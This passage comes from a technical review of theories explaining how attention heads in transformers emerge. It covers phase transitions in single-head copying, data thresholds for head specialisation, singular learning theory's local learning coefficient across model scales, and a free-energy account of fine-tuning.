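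Most of these theories use Bayesian statistics. They begin with a prior, which gives every weight setting a probability before training and usually favours small weights. Each training example then raises or lowers a setting's probability according to how well that setting predicts the example. The resulting distribution is the posterior, in which a solution's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings that implement it.

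### Phase transitions

In physics, a phase is a range of conditions in which a system's large-scale behaviour stays much the same. Physicists move a system between phases by changing a control parameter, such as temperature, and describe its state with an order parameter, such as density.

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* gives the example of water and vapour, where density changes abruptly although the forces between molecules are smooth. In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously but begins to change at a definite point. For example, as iron cools, its magnetism grows from zero below a critical temperature. A smooth change with neither a jump nor a definite starting point is a crossover.

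Suppose that a system settles wherever the function

$$s(m) = a m^2 + m^4$$

is lowest, and that the control parameter gradually lowers $a$. While $a$ is positive, the lowest point is $m = 0$. Once $a$ is negative, there are two lowest points, at $m = \pm\sqrt{-a/2}$, which is 0.1 when $a = -0.02$ and 0.5 when $a = -0.5$. The order parameter $m$ leaves zero at a definite moment but without a jump, so the transition is second-order. In a first-order transition the curve has two separate valleys. One slowly becomes deeper than the other, and the lowest point switches to a valley some distance away.

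*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the jumps and kinks that mark a transition are slightly rounded. An experiment on a real network can therefore agree with a predicted transition, but it can't prove that there is one.

### One head learning to copy

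Lavie and colleagues applied these ideas to the first half of an induction circuit. Their network has one attention head and reads sequences of random tokens. It must output the previous token at every position except the first, where it must output the last token of the sequence. The control parameter is the number of training sequences.

The researchers mathematically averaged over all the network's weights to get a probability for each possible attention pattern. Because no position in this task is special, they could describe the pattern as a mixture of two simpler ones, equal attention to all tokens and attention to the previous token, with an order parameter measuring the strength of each. The prior makes strong attention patterns less probable because they need large weights. The data make patterns that give the right outputs more probable, and this effect grows with the number of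 sequences.

They first studied linear attention, where the attention weights don't have to sum to one and can all be zero. With 20 training sequences, the head contributes nothing. With 100, it attends equally to every token, so its output shows which tokens are common in the sequence. The copying pattern starts to appear at around 300 sequences and is sharp by 800.

The first of these changes is a second-order transition. Reversing the sign of the whole attention pattern doesn't change how well the network can fit the data, so zero attention remains stable until there is enough data. The head then settles on one sign, which breaks the symmetry, so the later move from uniform attention to copying is a crossover.

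With softmax attention, the weights sum to one from the start, so uniform attention is the default and the first stage disappears. Only one order parameter remains, and its curve has two valleys, one near uniform attention and one near copying. The valleys are equally deep at about 300 sequences. Beyond that point the copying valley is deeper, so the attention pattern jumps and the loss drops.

The two valleys come from the way the softmax turns scores into attention. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens, uniform attention gives each token 0.01%. To double that for the right token, its score must exceed the others by log 2, or 0.69. To raise it to 1%, the score must exceed them by 4.6. The prior's penalty grows with the square of this difference, so it is about 44 times as large for the second change as for the first, but by Lavie and colleagues' formula the second change improves the fit more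 than a thousand times as much. A strong preference for the right token can therefore improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty even when a slight preference does not, so the best solution skips the states in between.

The researchers tested the theory on networks trained normally, using Adam with weight decay, and on networks sampled with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD adds random noise to gradient descent so that, given long enough, the network visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Both sets of networks closely matched the predicted order parameters, and the loss changed where the theory predicted across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. There were two exceptions, both in linear attention. Some Adam runs got stuck in worse solutions, and the researchers reported only the runs that reached the best one. The SGLD networks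 also departed from the theory for a while near the crossover. With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the predicted solution.

The theory assumes a very wide network, long sequences and strong regularisation. It covers a one-layer model and a task where the right answer is always given, whereas language models have to learn that copying the previous token is useful. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is a two-layer model, in which the copying head feeds an induction head.

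They also conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning, so nobody could predict the onset of copying from earlier measurements. This is too strong for a single training run, because their control parameter is dataset size and each point on their curves is a separate network at the end of training. Within a run, Gopalani and Hu saw attention to the right inputs rise gradually while the loss was almost flat, which a monitor could use as a warning. A lack of warning across dataset sizes would matter to someone who trains small models on small datasets to forecast what a larger run will produce.

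### Heads that need enough data

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, asked the same question about the syntax heads in BERT, which Chen and colleagues had seen form abruptly during training. To separate the effect of more data from that of more training steps, Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences. They trained each model on its dataset repeatedly, with the same words hidden each time, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text.

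They scored the heads by Chen and colleagues' method on 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The best head's score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Models trained on less data than this overfitted early and never developed syntax heads, while in models trained on more, the heads formed abruptly during training and remained. The four most common grammatical relations appeared at the same dataset size, which suggests that the model acquires them together.

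The stopping rule weakens this test. The theory concerns the best solution for a given dataset, regardless of the path training takes, but the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss depends on that path. When the researchers varied the learning rate, syntax heads still emerged as the data grew, but the learning rate can change the dataset size at which they emerge. Catteau and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with an explicit penalty on the weights and training to convergence.

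To get an exact result, they used Sagitova and colleagues' simplified model, in which the heads must find the one token that carries a signal. They replaced the endless supply of fresh examples with a fixed dataset of $N$ sequences, in which each token is a vector of $D$ numbers, and calculated which weights minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. The control parameter is $\alpha = N/D$.

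In the first version, the signal again has a constant component and a sign-flipping one. With little data, the two heads are identical in the best solution and detect only the constant component. At a critical value of $\alpha$, they begin to separate, one for each sign, and the error curve has a kink, marking a second-order transition.

When the penalty on weights is small, an extra phase comes between the two and delays real specialisation. In this phase, the heads differ from each other only because they fit accidental features of the training examples, and neither has learned anything about the flipping component. Two emergent heads may therefore have visibly different attention patterns without differing in any way that is useful on new text.

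In the second version, the signal has several components of different strengths, and the heads learn them one at a time, strongest first, as the amount of data increases. Each step is a separate second-order transition. This order is a property of the best solutions themselves, whereas the similar sequences over training time described in earlier sections might reflect only the order in which gradients grow. Networks trained from random starting points reached the predicted solutions. However, the calculation assumes that the solutions have a particular structure (replica symmetry), which the researchers did not prove for this model.

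Catteau and colleagues also calculated how much data an ideal statistician would need to detect each component. The threshold for a component of strength $\nu$ is $\alpha = 1/\nu^2$. With tokens of 4,000 numbers, a component of strength 5 becomes detectable at 160 sequences and one of strength 4 at 250. The attention heads need more data than this, so a dataset may contain enough information to detect a mechanism before it is large enough for the network's best solution to use that mechanism.

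### Statistical and dynamical causes

The same model shows how a critical amount of data relates to a critical time. Start at the saddle where the heads carry no signal, and let $m$ be their alignment with the strongest component. Let $C$ measure how sharply the loss curves downwards in that direction. With a fixed dataset and a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, the part of the training objective that depends on $m$ is, for small $m$,

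$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2 .$$

This has the same form as $am^2$ above. The penalty holds the heads at zero until $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$, after which the best solution uses the component. If the model instead trains on fresh data with no penalty, the alignment grows as $e^{C\tau}$ with time $\tau$, and the waiting time is about $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)/C$, where $\eta$ is the size of the starting weights. Doubling the curvature $C$ halves both the data needed and the waiting time.

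The wait also depends on the starting weights, which don't affect the data threshold, whereas the data threshold also depends on the penalty. A simulation in which each token was represented by 5,000 numbers agreed with both predictions. The exact correspondence needs a large penalty, plenty of data and tiny starting weights, and Catteau and colleagues derived it only for the first component.

Catteau and colleagues also repeated Yüksel and colleagues' experiment with three groups of past tokens, but trained the network to convergence on fixed datasets of increasing size. As the datasets grew, the network learned to use the groups in the same order as in the original experiment, most influential first, so the order doesn't depend on stopping training early. They accept that other sudden changes may come purely from training dynamics, with no matching change as the amount of data grows.

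### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, generalises the Bayesian argument to models in which many different weight settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, usually written $\lambda$ (not the penalty above). It describes the region of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that solution's loss. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$.

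With two weights $u$ and $v$ and a loss of $u^2 + v^2$, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region is then a strip whose area within a fixed neighbourhood is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100-fold but the strip's only 10-fold. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 to $\lambda$, and a direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing.

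Solutions with a low coefficient are called degenerate. Many nearby settings implement them, so they are easy to hit by chance, and in that sense they are simple. Watanabe's formula combines this with the fit:

$$F_n \approx n L + \lambda \log n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the solution's loss per example. The free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of the solution's total weight in the posterior, so the solution with the lowest $F_n$ is the most probable. The table compares an invented simple solution ($L = 0.30$, $\lambda = 5$) with a more accurate and more complex one ($L = 0.20$, $\lambda = 50$).

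| Examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 335 | 545 | Simple |
| 3,700 | 1,151 | 1,151 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 3,046 | 2,461 | Complex |

A hundred examples after the crossing point, the complex solution is more than 6,000 times as probable as the simple one. The extra data have changed the relative probability of the two solutions but not the solutions themselves.

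To estimate the coefficient for a real network, researchers sample weight settings around the trained ones, usually with SGLD, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The rise is smaller in a more degenerate region. This method assumes that the trained weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training.

### Stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed in the model.

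| Steps | Coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rising | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Rising | Common phrases of three or four tokens, using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falling | Previous-token heads start to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rising | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | Not specified | No distinct new mechanism |

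The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages. A second model, trained on regression problems, also had stages that mostly matched changes in its behaviour. Simpler measures of curvature did not reveal the boundaries between that model's stages.

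*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) used the same two-layer architecture and measured a coefficient for each head by varying only that head's weights. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Grouping heads by the shape of their curves separated previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that had memorised common phrases. These groups matched a classification based on the heads' behaviour. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that stored many phrases.

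Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but on computer code one head's was much higher. The researchers predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and ablation supported the prediction. They also found first-layer heads that, partway through training, stopped handling simple phrases and began feeding their output to a second-layer head that matches nested brackets. Swapping the first-layer heads' outputs on that path alone confirmed the change. Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to find where a head may have taken on a new job, then check by other means. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the coefficient's ranking of heads more than its values.

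### Later tests

Specialised heads can make a solution simpler, which complicates the link between new heads and complexity. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten numbers. Both heads first learned to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the numbers between them, and the coefficient fell as they specialised. It fell even without weight decay, which is often used to explain why models become simpler. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, one head instead learned to counteract the other's copying, much as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small, so the training data determine which kind of specialisation develops.

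*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether the change in free energy between two solutions predicts how long training takes to switch from one to the other. The prediction comes from an analogy with chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. The evidence was mixed in both settings, modular addition and a small model that stores more features than it has dimensions.

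Ji, Wang and Sun ran the most demanding test so far in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026). Other groups had already estimated coefficients for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but had no independently known circuit to compare them with. Ji and colleagues used interventions to map a 26-component circuit that Pythia 1B uses to close nested brackets, then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints.

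The standard sampler was unsuitable at this scale because it moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the result no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained solution. Ji and colleagues therefore used only settings that left the predictions almost unchanged. Within that region the loss was very close to quadratic, and at one standard setting, effects beyond ordinary curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate. Simpler curvature measures also capture most of what the coefficient measures there.

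Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints did correlate with changes in the damage from ablating it, with a median of 0.51. But pairing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so the correlation is largely a trend that all components share. At the final checkpoint, the coefficient and the ablation ranked components similarly on artificial bracket strings (a correlation of 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16). Unlike any of the local measures, the unsuitable sampler tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was, so it may be a useful marker of development even though it doesn't measure what the theory defines.

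### Whether degeneracy drives development

Hoogland and colleagues claim in their title that degeneracy drives development, but in the text they describe the evidence as preliminary and leave the causal question to future work. The weaker claim that the two are linked has reasonable support in small models. Stage boundaries that the researchers drew from the coefficient alone matched later findings about heads, and the coefficient separated heads by type without type labels.

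A link of this kind would exist even if degeneracy caused nothing. When a model gains an induction head, some weights that made little difference begin to matter, so the shape of the loss around them has to change. To show that degeneracy drives the process, researchers would need to alter degeneracy while keeping the data and the available solutions the same, and then find that the stages came earlier or later. Wang and Murfet intervened by reweighting training tokens, but this altered the data.

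Another gap is that Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas training follows a single path and may never reach the most probable solution. A 2023 study that Hoogland and colleagues cite found rapid transitions under both Bayesian sampling and gradient descent in small autoencoders, which is encouraging, but these are much simpler than language models. In the two-layer model, the coefficient fell just as previous-token heads formed, whereas in the usual account each switch lowers the loss and raises the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues note that a falling coefficient at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they consider the stages in which the coefficient falls an open problem.

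### Predictions that separate the theories

| Account | Prediction that the others do not make | Largest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | Copying appears in a jump with softmax attention and gradually without it | One-head networks |
| Catteau and colleagues | Below a certain dataset size, specialised heads are not part of the best solution, however long training lasts | A four-layer BERT model |
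| Singular learning theory | A less accurate solution can win early because more weight settings produce it | A two-layer language model for stages, Pythia 1B for the measurements |

Aoyama and colleagues found that, in language models, the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form falls as batch size to the power 0.37, so quadrupling the batch cuts the steps by about 40%. It would cut them by 75% if only the amount of data mattered, and would leave them unchanged if only the number of steps mattered. Neither a purely statistical account nor a purely dynamical one therefore fits the result.

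Nobody has tested these theories on attention heads in a fine-tuned language model. A Bayesian account of fine-tuning would need a prior centred on the base model's weights instead of on zero. Changes that need only small adjustments to those weights should then require few examples, and giving a head a new function should require more. Researchers could test this with Catteau and colleagues' method, by fine-tuning to convergence on fixed datasets of increasing size and scoring every head. Gupta and colleagues' base model began to follow hints after training on 200 ordinary examples, which suggests a very low threshold for that behaviour, but they didn't look for a threshold.

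The closest work on fine-tuning is the near-synonym study by Prakash and Dontabhaktuni. Its test with frozen embeddings ruled out a symmetry-breaking phase transition as the cause of the single-step jumps. A jump on a training curve is therefore poor evidence of a phase transition, even when the curve looks like a curve from physics.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) applies free energy to a model's answers instead of its weights. Many fine-tuning objectives reward good answers and penalise distance from the base model. If $p_0$ is the base model's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $E$ is low for good answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

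$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If right answers have an $E$ lower by 1 than wrong ones and $\beta = 0.2$, each right answer gains a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, over the wrong ones. A base model that is right 1% of the time would be right 60% of the time after fine-tuning, but one that is right once in a million attempts would be right only about once in 7,000. Fine-tuning of this kind can therefore make a rare ability look new and leave a nearly absent one still very rare. The paper uses the physics only to organise the argument and does not assume that jumps in performance are real phase transitions. It attributes skills that depend on new information to other mechanisms.
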